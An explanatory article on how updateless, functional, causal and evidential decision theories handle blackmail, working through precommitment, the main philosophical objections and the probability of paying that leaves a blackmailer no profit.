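# Committing to a Probability of Paying a Blackmailer in Updateless Decision Theory

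## What is the blackmail problem, and what does acting as if precommitted mean?

In the blackmail problem in decision theory, a blackmailer predicts how a target would respond to a threat, then decides whether to make it. If threatened, the target must pay or refuse. The blackmailer has more reason to threaten a target that would pay than one that would refuse, so many writers advise predictable agents to be the kind that never pays.

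An agent that always refuses to pay may still be threatened, though, and it suffers if the threat is carried out. It could instead let a weighted coin decide, with the chance of paying set low enough to make blackmail unprofitable. Whether a predictable agent should refuse every blackmailer, pay, or toss such a coin depends on which policy would have been best to choose beforehand, and on whether the agent has reason to stick to that policy once it has been threatened.

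In everyday usage, "blackmail" means only a threat to publish something damaging. Ravid and Raemon's *Blackmail / Extortion*, a reference entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, uses "extortion" for threatening people more generally to get something out of them. Decision theorists tend to call both blackmail, and the threatened harm can be anything from a scandal to a stock market crash. They care about what each party stands to lose. In *Assure and Threaten*, the philosopher Gauthier (1994) counts a declaration as a threat only if carrying it out would hurt both the person who makes it and the person who receives it. That condition matters here because a blackmailer with nothing to lose from a refusal could threaten everybody and wait for someone to pay.

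### The game

Suppose a newly elected mayor has a secret, and somebody who knows it is thinking of demanding money. If the mayor pays, the mayor loses r and the blackmailer gains g. If the mayor refuses, the secret comes out, the mayor loses a larger amount h, and the blackmailer loses k. These gains and losses are relative to the case in which no threat comes. Let r = 10, h = 100, g = 20 and k = 1.

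| | Mayor pays | Mayor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | mayor −10, blackmailer +20 | mayor −100, blackmailer −1 |
| No threat | 0 for both | 0 for both |

The numbers in the table are utilities, so they measure how much each outcome matters to each party and need not match the sum paid. The table also assumes that the blackmailer carries out the threat whenever the mayor refuses to pay. A real blackmailer might not, since publishing the secret earns nothing once the mayor has refused.

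Game theorists solve a game like this by starting with the last decision. Once threatened, the mayor compares a loss of 10 with a loss of 100 and pays. The blackmailer can work this out in advance, compares a gain of 20 with nothing, and makes the threat. An agent that decides only after being threatened therefore loses 10 by choosing the better of its two options. If the mayor were certain to refuse, the blackmailer would compare a loss of 1 with nothing and make no threat, and the mayor would lose nothing. So being willing to lose 100 saves the mayor 10, and the mayor never actually loses the 100 if the blackmailer predicts correctly and cares only about profit.

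Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning neither party could gain by changing only its own plan. Only the outcome where the blackmailer threatens and the mayor pays remains when we reason backward from the last move, because once threatened, the mayor would want to pay instead of refusing as planned.

The obvious remedy is precommitment, which means binding oneself in advance to an act one would otherwise be tempted not to do. The mayor might leave a bond with a lawyer and forfeit it on paying any blackmailer. If losing the bond costs the mayor more than 90, refusing is the better option even after a threat, and anyone who knows about the bond can see this. LessWrong's *Pre-Commitment* calls such arrangements "formal" precommitment, which includes public declarations, deposits and rewriting one's own source code. It contrasts them with "effective" precommitment, the idea that in a deterministic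 world an agent is already bound to whatever it is going to do, and an observer who knew enough about the agent could foresee it. On that view, the bond only makes the mayor easier to predict.

A policy is a rule, fixed before any observation, that gives an act for everything the agent might observe. The mayor might observe a threat or no threat, and has a decision to make only if there is a threat, so without chance the only two policies are to pay when threatened or to refuse. Under a mixed strategy, the mayor pays a threat with some probability q and refuses otherwise, so q = 1 means always paying and q = 0 means always refusing.

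A coin can protect the mayor only if q is small enough that the blackmailer expects to lose by making the threat. A fair coin (q = 0.5) gives the blackmailer an even chance of gaining 20 or losing 1. That is an average gain of 9.5, so the blackmailer makes the threat. The mayor then has an even chance of losing 10 or 100, for an average loss of 55, which is far worse than simply paying.

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, points out that an agent's choice to toss a coin is still a deterministic result of its decision procedure. A blackmailer who understood the procedure could therefore know q without knowing how the coin will land. Coin tosses get little attention in this literature. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, follow the usual convention of restricting agents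 to deterministic policies, and mention in a footnote that one can model a random policy by letting the agent observe a source of randomness before it decides.

### Four theories of choice

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best effects. To compare two acts, the agent imagines switching from one to the other while everything the act does not cause stays the same. The threat has already arrived when the mayor chooses, and no choice can change that, so a mayor who follows CDT pays.

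Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news, given everything one already knows. An EDT agent can care about what its choice reveals as well as what it causes. This makes no difference in the mayor's case, because the mayor has already seen the threat and no longer needs evidence about whether it will come. Paying is the better news, so the EDT agent pays too.

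EDT and CDT do disagree about a stranger kind of blackmail that Soares and Fallenstein (2014) devised in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. An artificial agent that trades stocks believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher, who is honest and predicts the agent perfectly, finds out whether the scandal is real. The researcher then sends a letter asking for $100 million in two cases only: there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The researcher explains all this in the letter. An EDT agent that receives the letter pays, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal (a loss of $100 million) and refusing is evidence that there is one (a loss of $150 million). A CDT agent refuses, because paying can't change whether the scandal is real. An agent that pays loses $100 million in 99.6% of cases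 and $150 million in the rest, about $100.2 million on average. An agent that refuses loses $0.6 million on average. CDT gives the better answer here, but the letter is not a threat in the proper sense, since the researcher has no power over the scandal.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is the view that one should carry out the policy that looked best before one made any observations. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the optimal agent as the one whose mapping from observations to actions is best according to its prior beliefs. The theory is called "updateless" because the agent, when choosing how to act, still considers the possibilities that its observations have ruled out.

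Functional decision theory (FDT), proposed by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, is closely related to UDT. An FDT agent chooses the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure, including in a blackmailer's forecast. MacDermott and colleagues describe FDT as CDT with two changes: the agent picks a rule for deciding without conditioning on what it has observed, and it treats everything that logically depends on that rule as affected by its choice. Against a blackmailer who predicts correctly and threatens only for profit, a UDT or FDT agent can do no better than refuse.

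### Choosing a policy instead of an act

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the contrast with a case they call counterfactual blackmail. The trading agent has grown rich, and a researcher has obtained its source code. As before, the researcher is honest and predicts the agent perfectly. The researcher has also written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost both of them at least $150 million. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, and the agent can stop it only by wiring $100 million in that time. The researcher is very averse to risk and will release the virus only when quite sure the agent would pay.

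Once the virus is released, an agent that follows CDT compares losing 100 by paying with losing 150 or more by refusing, and pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. Yet someone who accepted CDT and was designing an agent for this situation would build one that refuses, because the design affects whether the researcher releases the virus. CDT's answer therefore depends on whether the choice is what to do after the release or what kind of agent to build beforehand.

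Policy selection removes the mismatch. The agent first finds the mapping from observations to acts that has the best expected result, then takes the act this mapping assigns to what it has actually observed. The best policy is to refuse on seeing the virus, so an agent that sees the virus refuses. Soares and Fallenstein admit that it may seem strange for an agent to disregard its own observation in this way. They explain that the agent acts as though it could not tell whether it is really seeing the virus or exists only in the researcher's prediction. They also argue for selecting policies in general, because an agent that does so can imitate one that responds to each observation as it comes, whenever that is the best policy, but not the other way round.

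That argument concerns the average over all possible outcomes, judged beforehand. An agent that refuses and gets the virus anyway still does worse than one that paid.

Soares and Fallenstein compare two policies, always paying and never paying. In their example, tossing a fair coin to decide whether to pay would deter the researcher just as well as never paying. The researcher would face an even chance of gaining $100 million or losing $150 million, an average loss of $25 million, and would not release the virus without being quite sure of payment. The same policy would not deter the mayor's blackmailer, who has much less to lose from a refusal. So the argument for policy selection shows why an agent should not reliably pay, but it does not by itself show that the agent should always refuse.

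### Why binding oneself later can be too late

Soares and Fallenstein designed their retro blackmail case to show that an agent can't rely on CDT to make it bind itself in time, even if it foresees the blackmail. The virus and the sums are the same, but now the researcher has a copy of the agent's original source code. After the code is copied but before the decision about the virus, the agent gets a chance to rewrite itself so that it would refuse to pay. The researcher knows about this chance and accounts for it in the prediction.

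The agent does best if it is the kind that takes the chance to rewrite itself. The researcher would deduce from the original code that the agent was going to rewrite itself and refuse to pay, and so would not use the virus. But a CDT agent does not rewrite itself, because the researcher's forecast is based on the old code and nothing the agent does now can cause that forecast to change. If the researcher predicts that the agent will pay, the virus is coming, and the agent will want to be free to pay. If the researcher predicts that it will refuse, no virus is coming and rewriting itself gains the agent nothing. The researcher foresees that the agent will leave itself as it is, so the virus arrives. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that a CDT agent sure of being in this position would pay up to $49 million to avoid being rewritten, nearly the whole difference between paying the blackmailer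 and suffering the crash.

CDT agents can see value in commitment. One that expects future predictions of its behavior to cause it trouble will rewrite itself, because the rewrite will affect those predictions. But it remains vulnerable to predictions whose causes predate the rewrite, and anyone with its original code can arrange such a prediction. Choosing among policies doesn't fix this on its own. Soares and Fallenstein note that a version of CDT that did so would refuse to pay in counterfactual blackmail but still pay in retro blackmail, because it would treat its original code as something separate that its choice can't affect. UDT therefore needs a second idea, which it shares with FDT. The agent treats its choice as determining what its decision algorithm outputs, and the researcher's copy runs the same algorithm.

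An agent that acts as if precommitted does not need to bind itself on any particular date. When it receives a threat, it asks what it would have committed itself to if it could have done so before anyone predicted it, and does that. It is never too late to do this, because it doesn't depend on an earlier act of binding. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that people hardly face the retro problem, since nobody has been modelling their earlier selves closely enough. For a human target, a general resolution made today would work nearly as well. The problem matters much more for a computer program, because somebody may have kept its original code.

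### Where the idea comes from

Derek Parfit had already worked through part of this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined people who can see one another's dispositions. They would benefit from becoming "threat-fulfillers", who always carry out their threats, and others could protect themselves by becoming "threat-ignorers", who disregard threats even when this makes things worse. Someone who made threats only for gain would have no reason to threaten a threat-ignorer. But Parfit held that it could be rational to make oneself a threat-ignorer and still irrational to ignore a threat whose fulfilment would be a disaster.

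Gauthier rejected that division. He argued that we should judge a way of deliberating by the whole effect of using it, including the courses of action it opens up, and that an act is rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it. His best illustration is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A wealthy scholar will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you sincerely intend to drink a toxin the next morning that will make you ill for a day. The scholar is very good at reading intentions, and the money depends only on the intention. Gauthier observed that most people would think it sensible to have themselves strapped to a couch overnight, with a tube in the mouth and a time lock on the vial, if that were the only way to convince the scholar. He argued that it must then be even more sensible to decide to drink the toxin and then drink it, since this earns the same money without the night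 on the couch.

Gauthier extended this to policies of making threats, and suggested that the rational answer to a would-be threatener may be a policy of "threat resistance". Unlike UDT, he required that when the time comes to act, the agent still expect to be better off than if it had never adopted the policy. He therefore thought that a rational agent could not sincerely make an apocalyptic threat, one the agent would lose more by carrying out than the whole policy could ever gain. A target's refusal may not pass the same test. A mayor who faces a single threat in a lifetime and refuses loses 100, while a mayor with no policy would have lost 10. The refusal meets Gauthier's standard only if the policy has deterred enough other blackmailers to make up for the extra loss of 90.

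Soares and Fallenstein credit Gauthier with the idea of choosing among policies, and Wei Dai with the theory built on it. Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* appeared on LessWrong on 13 August 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*, and did not yet use the name UDT. Dai asked the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm that receives a string of data and must return an output. The algorithm considers every program that might call it, works out how each would run for each possible output, and returns the output whose results it prefers overall. It never explicitly revises its probabilities in light of the data.

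Dai's first example was counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor tosses a coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. An agent that starts with $100 and faces a perfect predictor ends up with $5,050 on average if it would pay, and $100 if it would not. It should therefore pay even after seeing the coin land heads. In blackmail the signs are reversed, but the agent likewise improves its overall prospects by accepting a loss in a situation it would rather not be in. The philosopher Christopher Meacham proposed a similar rule in 2010, that an agent should act as it would have precommitted to act.

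In the same year Stuart Armstrong posted *The Blackmail Equation* on LessWrong, about a baron who can credibly commit himself to exposing his affair with a countess unless she pays. The first comment asked what stops the countess from having precommitted never to respond to blackmail. Someone answered that whoever precommits first wins, and someone else replied that neither can be first, because an agent's source code already fixes what it will do, and all that anyone can do at a particular time is let others know about it. A commenter answering a user called FAWS put the updateless position in a practical form, called "free precommitment", in which an agent that wishes it could go back and change its source code so that it would now be committed to some act should just do the act.

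Philosophers disagree about whether a target who never actually precommitted should refuse to pay. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, describes this as a disagreement about how to measure rationality. Soares and Yudkowsky judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it serves the agent. The more common view is that the rational choice can leave people worse off than the irrational one, in which case a threatened target should pay and regret being so predictable. The essay on commitment suggests a compromise, in which people may call refusal irrational as long as they agree that it would be good to commit to it now. This is enough for comparing refusal with flipping a coin, because both sides can ask which commitment would have been best, and neither has to assume that the answer is never to pay.

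## Why would an updateless agent refuse outright?

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, argue for refusing with a case they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both the blackmailer and the target, and has written a program to publish it on the internet, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. When the program starts, it sends the target a letter. The blackmailer can't stop it after that, and it will publish the information unless the target pays $1,000 within 24 hours. The blackmailer wants the money but fears exposure, and so runs the program only after predicting that the target will pay. These predictions are always right.

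Unlike the mayor, this target can't hope that the blackmailer is bluffing, because the program carries out the threat automatically. The case is otherwise close to Soares and Fallenstein's counterfactual blackmail, but the researcher with the virus demanded two thirds of what the crash would cost the agent, while this blackmailer demands only a thousandth of the damage. That makes refusing harder to justify.

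### What the agent compares

Suppose the letter arrives. An agent that follows CDT or EDT pays, for the same reasons as in the mayor's case.

An FDT agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure paid in response to such letters, and what would happen if it refused. If the procedure pays, the blackmailer foresees this and runs the program, so the agent is practically certain to get a letter and lose $1,000. If the procedure refuses, a letter would cost the agent $1,000,000, but the blackmailer foresees the refusal and never runs the program, so the agent loses nothing. The agent therefore refuses. A UDT agent reaches the same answer by comparing the two policies as if the letter had not yet come.

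The agent refuses to pay even after receiving the letter. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that this ignores the evidence. The agent uses the letter to identify the decision it faces, which is what to do on receiving a letter, but does not use it to rule out the possibility that no letter was sent. In their view, an agent should take seriously the idea that if it chose differently, it would have seen something different.

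Against a blackmailer who never errs and cares only about profit, an agent that always refuses loses nothing. It does as well as if the blackmailer did not exist, so neither a subtler rule nor randomizing could improve on refusal. The policy is also stable, because an FDT agent does not need a bond like the mayor's to keep to it and would not want to switch to CDT temporarily, even after opening the letter. If its procedure were to switch whenever a letter came, it would pay, and the blackmailer would have foreseen that too.

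### A blackmailer who sometimes errs

Real blackmailers make mistakes, and a target that refuses to pay stands to lose the most from them. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore suppose that the blackmailer has a 0.09% chance of wrongly predicting that a refuser will pay. They assume that a target that would pay always gets the letter, and so loses $1,000. A target that would refuse gets the letter 0.09% of the time and then loses $1,000,000, for an average loss of $900. The FDT agent refuses because this average loss is smaller, even though it knows on opening the letter that the blackmailer has misjudged it and that refusing will cost it $1,000,000.

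The point at which the answer changes is easy to find. Let e be the probability that a threat arrives even though the target's policy makes it unprofitable. With r and h as before, a target that always pays loses r, and one that always refuses loses e × h on average. Refusing is better as long as e × h is less than r, or

e < r/h.

In mechanical blackmail, r/h is 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.1%, so the agent should refuse if e is below 0.1% and pay if it is above. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the agent pays if the chance of error is 0.011%, but this does not fit their arithmetic, because refusing would then cost only $110 on average, less than the $1,000 payment. They probably meant 0.11%, which gives $1,100.

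Suppose there are ten thousand targets. If all of them would pay, they all get letters and lose $10 million in total. If all of them would refuse and e is 0.09%, about nine get letters and lose $9 million in total. If e is 0.11%, about eleven get letters and lose $11 million, so the group would have done better to pay. Anyone who had to learn the error rate from experience would find these two cases hard to tell apart, since chance alone could easily produce eleven letters when nine are expected.

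The smaller the demand is relative to the threatened harm, the more accurate the blackmailer's predictions must be for refusing to be better than paying. In counterfactual blackmail, refusing is better unless e exceeds two thirds. For the mayor, the limit is 10%. If the blackmailer is equally likely to mistake a payer for a refuser, some payers avoid blackmail, and the limit becomes r/(r+h), which is about 9% for the mayor and still almost exactly 0.1% in mechanical blackmail.

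An FDT agent therefore refuses only blackmailers whose threats depend closely enough on what it would do. An unresponsive blackmailer makes the threat whatever the target's policy is, because of error, stubbornness or prior commitment. If a target meets enough of these blackmailers, e rises above r/h and the FDT agent pays. "Never pay" summarizes the theory well only where such blackmailers are rare or the demands are large.

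The $900 is also the first sign that the target might do better than refusing. Yudkowsky and Soares compare only paying for certain and refusing for certain. In a footnote they mention a preferred version of FDT in which the agent chooses a whole policy, but such a policy still assigns one definite act to each observation. They don't offer the blackmailer's target a coin, though they do consider one in a problem where Death predicts which city a traveller will be in and waits there. In that problem, they criticize CDT agents for declining to pay $1 for a truly random coin that would give them an even chance of surviving.

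### Practical reasons for a flat rule

A target might have good reasons to refuse outright even if randomizing would serve it slightly better. To choose the odds, it would need to know how often it can pay without attracting blackmailers, which depends on what the blackmailer stands to gain and lose. The mayor would have to guess how badly a stranger fears exposure, and a wrong guess can leave the mayor much worse off, as the fair coin example showed. A mayor who always refuses doesn't need to guess, because a threat is then unprofitable for any blackmailer who loses anything by it.

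Blackmailers would also learn to mislead a target that adjusted its probability of paying for each of them. The more a blackmailer would lose from a refusal, the more often the target can pay without making the threat profitable, so every blackmailer would want to exaggerate that loss. An agent that always refuses gives them no reason to do this, since it would treat them the same way whatever they had to lose.

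A flat rule is also easier to verify, which matters when potential blackmailers can't read the target's mind and have to judge from its record. A single known payment disproves a mayor's claim never to pay, but almost any short record is consistent with a claim to pay one threat in twenty. A mayor who does pay one in twenty has a 36% chance of refusing twenty threats in a row, and would then look just like a mayor who never pays. A mayor who in fact pays half the time could make the same claim and explain away two or three payments as bad luck.

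These are reasons for refusing when the target knows little about the blackmailer, or the blackmailer knows little about the target. They are weaker if the target is a program whose code anybody can inspect and the blackmailer's payoffs are common knowledge. Even under the flat rule, the target needs a rough estimate of e and of its own losses to know that refusing beats paying. The target also suffers the full harm whenever somebody makes the threat anyway.

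### Schwarz's objection

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, imagines that you have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it came out, and that you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. He thinks you should obviously pay once the threat has come. The FDT agent refuses because people who refuse are unlikely to get blackmailed. Schwarz asks how that could matter to somebody who has already been blackmailed and can no longer choose to avoid the threat.

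In this problem, the blackmailer is extremely reliable but can make mistakes, so someone committed to refusing can still end up in this position. You are also certain that nothing similar will ever happen to you again, so refusing can't protect you by discouraging other blackmailers.

One reader of the post, whom Schwarz addresses as James, objected that an FDT agent would pay a fallible blackmailer if the demand were small enough. Schwarz agreed that it might, depending on how fallible the blackmailer was, but pointed out that the agent would still refuse to pay the dollar to a sufficiently reliable one. Both are right. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, the FDT agent refuses to pay $1 only when e is below one in a million. Nobody has ever met a blackmailer that accurate, and our confidence that one should pay the dollar may come partly from experience with ordinary people, whom an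 FDT agent would also pay. The example still shows that the theories disagree about what to do when facing such an accurate blackmailer.

Schwarz also questions whether FDT agents do better than CDT agents. Among people who have received the threat, those who pay do far better. He accepts that FDT agents receive fewer threats, and that in a population of purely selfish agents they often do better on average. The ten thousand targets show how both can be true. Compared with paying, nine refusers are each $999,000 worse off and the other 9,991 are each $1,000 better off, so the refusers are $1 million ahead as a group. Schwarz would rather compare theories by how well their followers do in a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how they got into them. He says he can't prove this is the better test, just as he can't prove from neutral premises that refusing to pay the dollar is irrational.

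This preference rests on a view about what an agent controls. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, a post about sequences of choices, Schwarz argues that an agent controls only what it does now and should treat its own later acts like somebody else's. The best plan may therefore include an act that would be irrational when the time came. On his view, evaluating the whole plan at once assumes control over later choices that no one has. A mayor setting a policy on blackmail in January therefore faces a different problem from the same mayor opening a blackmailer's letter in June, and the January answer doesn't settle the June one.

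He also has a more technical complaint. We normally judge an act by what would happen if we did it, but the FDT agent judges refusal mainly by a situation in which no letter comes and it has nothing to refuse. The agent also has to suppose that a fixed mathematical function gives an output it doesn't actually give. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false supposition of this kind, so the agent needs some other way to work out what would follow, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they don't have a general account of one. This is a serious gap in FDT as a theory of choice, but it weakens the case for refusing blackmail less, since anyone can compare a population of payers with a population of refusers without supposing anything impossible.

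Schwarz thinks a better way to make an agent resist blackmail is to change what it wants. A target proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in can follow CDT and refuse, and blackmailers will leave it alone for the same reason they leave FDT agents alone. In mechanical blackmail, the target would have to mind paying as much as it would mind losing another $999,000. James replied that this gives up the distinction between an agent's goals and its strategies. Another problem is that a proud agent keeps refusing however many unresponsive blackmailers it meets, unless its pride happens to vary with their number, whereas an FDT agent pays when e rises above 0.1%.

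### What kind of agent to be

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the person holding the letter that agents do better if they are the kind that refuses, and that nobody can be that kind of agent while planning to make an exception when a letter comes. A LessWrong user called dxu returned to the idea that the target can't tell whether it has really received a threat or exists only in the blackmailer's prediction, and argued that a target that refuses is very probably hypothetical. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was the real version of himself, and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical.

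The reply about kinds of agent is more convincing without the doubt about one's own existence. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that if the world is deterministic, a CDT agent will perform only one act, yet it deliberates by imagining that it performs others. An FDT agent similarly imagines different outputs of its decision procedure. They argue that if it makes no sense to say that the FDT agent controls what kind of agent it is, it makes no sense to say that the CDT agent controls what it does. This argument defends refusers against the charge that they are deluded about their powers, but it does not show that someone with one letter to answer should care about the average result for everyone who might have received one.

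In Newcomb's problem, a predictor offers you a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and you may take both or only the opaque one. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Agents that follow causal decision theory take both boxes because the contents are already fixed, while agents that follow functional decision theory take only the opaque one. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz has some sympathy for the idea that an ideally rational agent could bind itself to take one box if it knew about the problem before the prediction. But he holds that an agent bound in this way makes no decision when the boxes appear and only carries out its plan. On this view, a blackmail target might be right to bind itself to refuse, and might then refuse, without ever rationally choosing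 to refuse.

Schwarz denies that such dispositions do better in general. In a variant he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon fills the opaque box only for people who would have taken both boxes in the original problem. Everyone now takes both boxes, but the original one-boxers leave with $1,000 and the original two-boxers with $1,001,000. Similarly, an eccentric might give a fortune to anyone who would pay a blackmailer. Yudkowsky and Soares reply to such cases by restricting their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand. They admit that they have no precise definition of fairness, and Schwarz thinks the demon is no less fair than the original predictor.

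For blackmail, at least, we don't need a definition. A target choosing a disposition for the actual world has much more reason to prepare for blackmailers, who are a familiar danger, than for eccentrics who would reward a willingness to pay.

### Commitment instead of choice

If the two sides agree about what to commit to but disagree about what to choose, perhaps theories like FDT are theories of commitment rather than choice. Schmied proposes this reading in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, and asks the reader to make a "great commitment" now to always do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. Someone who has made it refuses the blackmailer out of something like loyalty to their past self.

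Schmied tests the proposal on a case adapted from the philosopher William MacAskill. A predictor, long dead, has left you two boxes, and you mustrely on what you can see and what you know of its accuracy. The right box will cover your living room in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. The left box contains a live bomb if the predictor expected you to choose right when you saw a bomb there, and is empty otherwise. You can see the bomb. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and you are the last person in the universe. An FDT agent that would have accepted a one in a trillion trillion risk of burning to death to avoid the cleaning takes the left box and burns to death. This is the same comparison as in mechanical blackmail, e × h against r, with more extreme numbers. Schmied thinks a person who had made the great commitment might take the bomb, and that this would at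 least be understandable, as keeping a terrible promise is.

The proposal makes refusal easier to accept, but it moves the difficulty to the moment when the bound person acts. If they can still reconsider, Schwarz's question returns, and if they can't, the commitment has turned them into the automaton he described. Schmied believes that people can bind themselves by resolving to do things, as when someone decides at night to get up early and does so, but says it is an empirical question whether anyone could keep such a resolution with their life at stake. Schmied also doesn't think the proposal ultimately succeeds, because nobody can avoid the metaphysical questions it tries to set aside. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, surveys philosophers' arguments that a rational agent can stick to a plan against its present preferences, including the argument that it may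 be rational not to reconsider.

The wider dispute is still open. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that writers often claim one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. Sjölander suggests measuring what would happen if everyone in a population had to follow a given theory. This measure would presumably count the threats that blackmailers never make, as defenders of refusal want, but someone who agrees with Schwarz could reject it for that reason.

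Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends CDT and two-boxing in any version of Newcomb's problem that people could stage with present technology. He makes an exception for a nearly perfect predictor, which he argues would have to simulate the person's thoughts. On a functionalist view of the mind, the simulation would be conscious and unable to tell that it was a simulation. CDT would then recommend taking one box, because that choice might be what causes the opaque box to be filled. Similarly, a blackmail target who follows CDT and suspects they are in the blackmailer's simulation would have some reason to refuse, because refusing there could prevent the real threat. If the simulations are somewhat unreliable and the predictor runs several, Neal finds that the person may do best to choose at random.

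## How often can the target pay without making blackmail profitable?

Deciding whether to pay by flipping a fair coin would deter the researcher with the virus but not the mayor's blackmailer. The target can find the highest probability of paying that still deters a particular blackmailer by comparing what that blackmailer stands to gain and lose.

### The break-even point

Suppose the blackmailer knows q, carries out the threat whenever the target refuses, and cares only about its average result. A threat brings it a gain of g with probability q and a loss of k with probability 1 − q, so on average the threat is worth

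qg − (1 − q)k.

Making no threat is worth nothing. The blackmailer therefore expects to lose by threatening when qg is less than (1 − q)k. Adding qk to both sides gives q(g + k) < k, and dividing by g + k gives

q < k/(g + k).

The right-hand side is the threshold, q*. For the mayor's blackmailer, who gains 20 or loses 1, q* is 1/21, or about 4.8%. At this rate, the mayor pays one threat in 21 on average. The blackmailer gains 20 from that one and loses 1 on each of the other 20, so it breaks even.

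At q*, the blackmailer does equally well by threatening and by leaving the mayor alone, so it might do either. The mayor should therefore pay slightly less often than q*. Paying one threat in 22 is rare enough, since the blackmailer then gains 20 and loses 21 over 22 threats, but paying one in 20 is too often.

The target's average loss is greatest when the probability of paying is just above the threshold. A mayor who would pay one threat in twenty is threatened and loses 95.5 on average, because there is a 95% chance of refusing and losing 100. A mayor who always pays loses only 10, so above the threshold, where the blackmailer makes the threat anyway, the mayor would do better to pay every time. Leaving a margin below the threshold makes it less likely that the target will exceed it by mistake. Each percentage point of margin lowers the blackmailer's expected payoff per threat by a hundredth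 of g + k, which is only 0.21 for the mayor's blackmailer.

### Three blackmailers compared

In *The Blackmail Equation*, the baron and the countess each lose 100 if their affair is revealed, and a payment moves 10 from the countess to the baron. If he revealed the affair after being paid, he would end up with −90 and she with −110, so he is better off keeping quiet once he has the money. He therefore gains 10 if she pays, and loses 100 if she refuses and he carries out his threat.

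Yudkowsky and Soares use dollars to represent how much each outcome matters to the agents, so the dollar amounts in mechanical blackmail can go into the formula without conversion.

| Target | Blackmailer's gain if paid (g) | Blackmailer's loss if refused (k) | Threshold (q*) | Record at which the blackmailer breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor | 20 | 1 | about 4.8% | 1 payment to 20 refusals |
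| Countess | 10 | 100 | about 90.9% | 10 payments to 1 refusal |
| Target of mechanical blackmail | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | about 99.9% | 1,000 payments to 1 refusal |

The baron would lose 1 on average per threat even if the countess paid nine times in ten. In mechanical blackmail, if the target refused only two letters in a thousand, the blackmailer would lose about $1,000 on average by running the program.

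The formula does not include the target's own losses, r and h. In the last two cases, publication hurts both sides equally, so the high threshold can seem to reflect the harm to the target. If a stranger who would lose only 1 from a refusal made the same demand of the countess, she would still lose 10 by paying or 100 by refusing, but the threshold would fall from 91% to 1/11, about 9%. If the mayor's secret were a hundred times more damaging to the mayor, the threshold would still be 1/21.

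The formula also changes what a blackmailer should threaten. In *The Blackmail Equation*, the baron adds that he will burn his palace and kill his dogs if the countess refuses. This does him no harm if she is certain to pay, because he never has to do it. But if she pays only nine times in ten, and a refusal would now make him lose 1,000, his expected loss from blackmailing her rises from 1 to 91.

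If the countess paid 90% of the time whatever the demand, the baron could raise his demand to 12 and make an average profit of 0.8. She therefore needs a separate probability of paying for each demand, just under 83% if he asks for 20 and just under 67% if he asks for 50. The rule for answering unfair offers in bargaining works similarly.

Criminals at the other extreme risk almost nothing. *To pay or not* (Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright, 2019) studies ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key. The paper adapts Harvey Lapan and Todd Sandler's model of hostage-taking, in which a criminal gains the ransom if an attack succeeds and loses some amount if it fails. The criminal attacks only if the chance of failure is below g/(g + k), where g is the ransom and k is the loss from a failed attack. This limit equals one minus the threshold.

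In their model, attacks fail because of antivirus software or careful users, and a victim whose files are worth more than the ransom always pays. But the criminal's expected profit would be the same if attacks failed at the same rate because victims refused to pay. Cartwright and colleagues observe that protection has to be almost perfect to deter anybody, because sending fraudulent emails costs so little. If the ransom is $500 and a failed attempt costs $1, attempts must fail more than 99.8% of the time. A victim who had no protection and refused at random could therefore pay only about one ransom in five hundred without making attacks profitable.

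### Blackmailers who back down

The countess's threshold is as high as 91% only if the baron really does expose the affair when she refuses, even though he would lose 100 and gain nothing by doing so.

Suppose a blackmailer carries out a refused threat only with probability f. The blackmailer then loses fk on average when the target refuses, and the threshold becomes fk/(g + fk). This is 50% for a baron who carries out one refused threat in ten. It is zero for a baron who always backs down, because he loses nothing by threatening, so any chance of payment makes it worthwhile.

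The countess has less to fear from such a baron. If he backs down nine times in ten, she loses 10 on average by refusing, the same as by paying. If he always backs down and she knows it, she can refuse. The hardest blackmailer to deter with a coin is one who carries out threats often enough to frighten the target but loses little by doing so.

Some blackmailers may even gain from carrying out a threat. The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that doing so makes later threats more credible and may earn the threatener respect, as it can in the mafia, but it says the effect on reputation is probably bad for the threatener in most cases. If the reputational effect is good enough to outweigh the other costs, k is negative, and no policy will deter the blackmailer, not even firm refusal.

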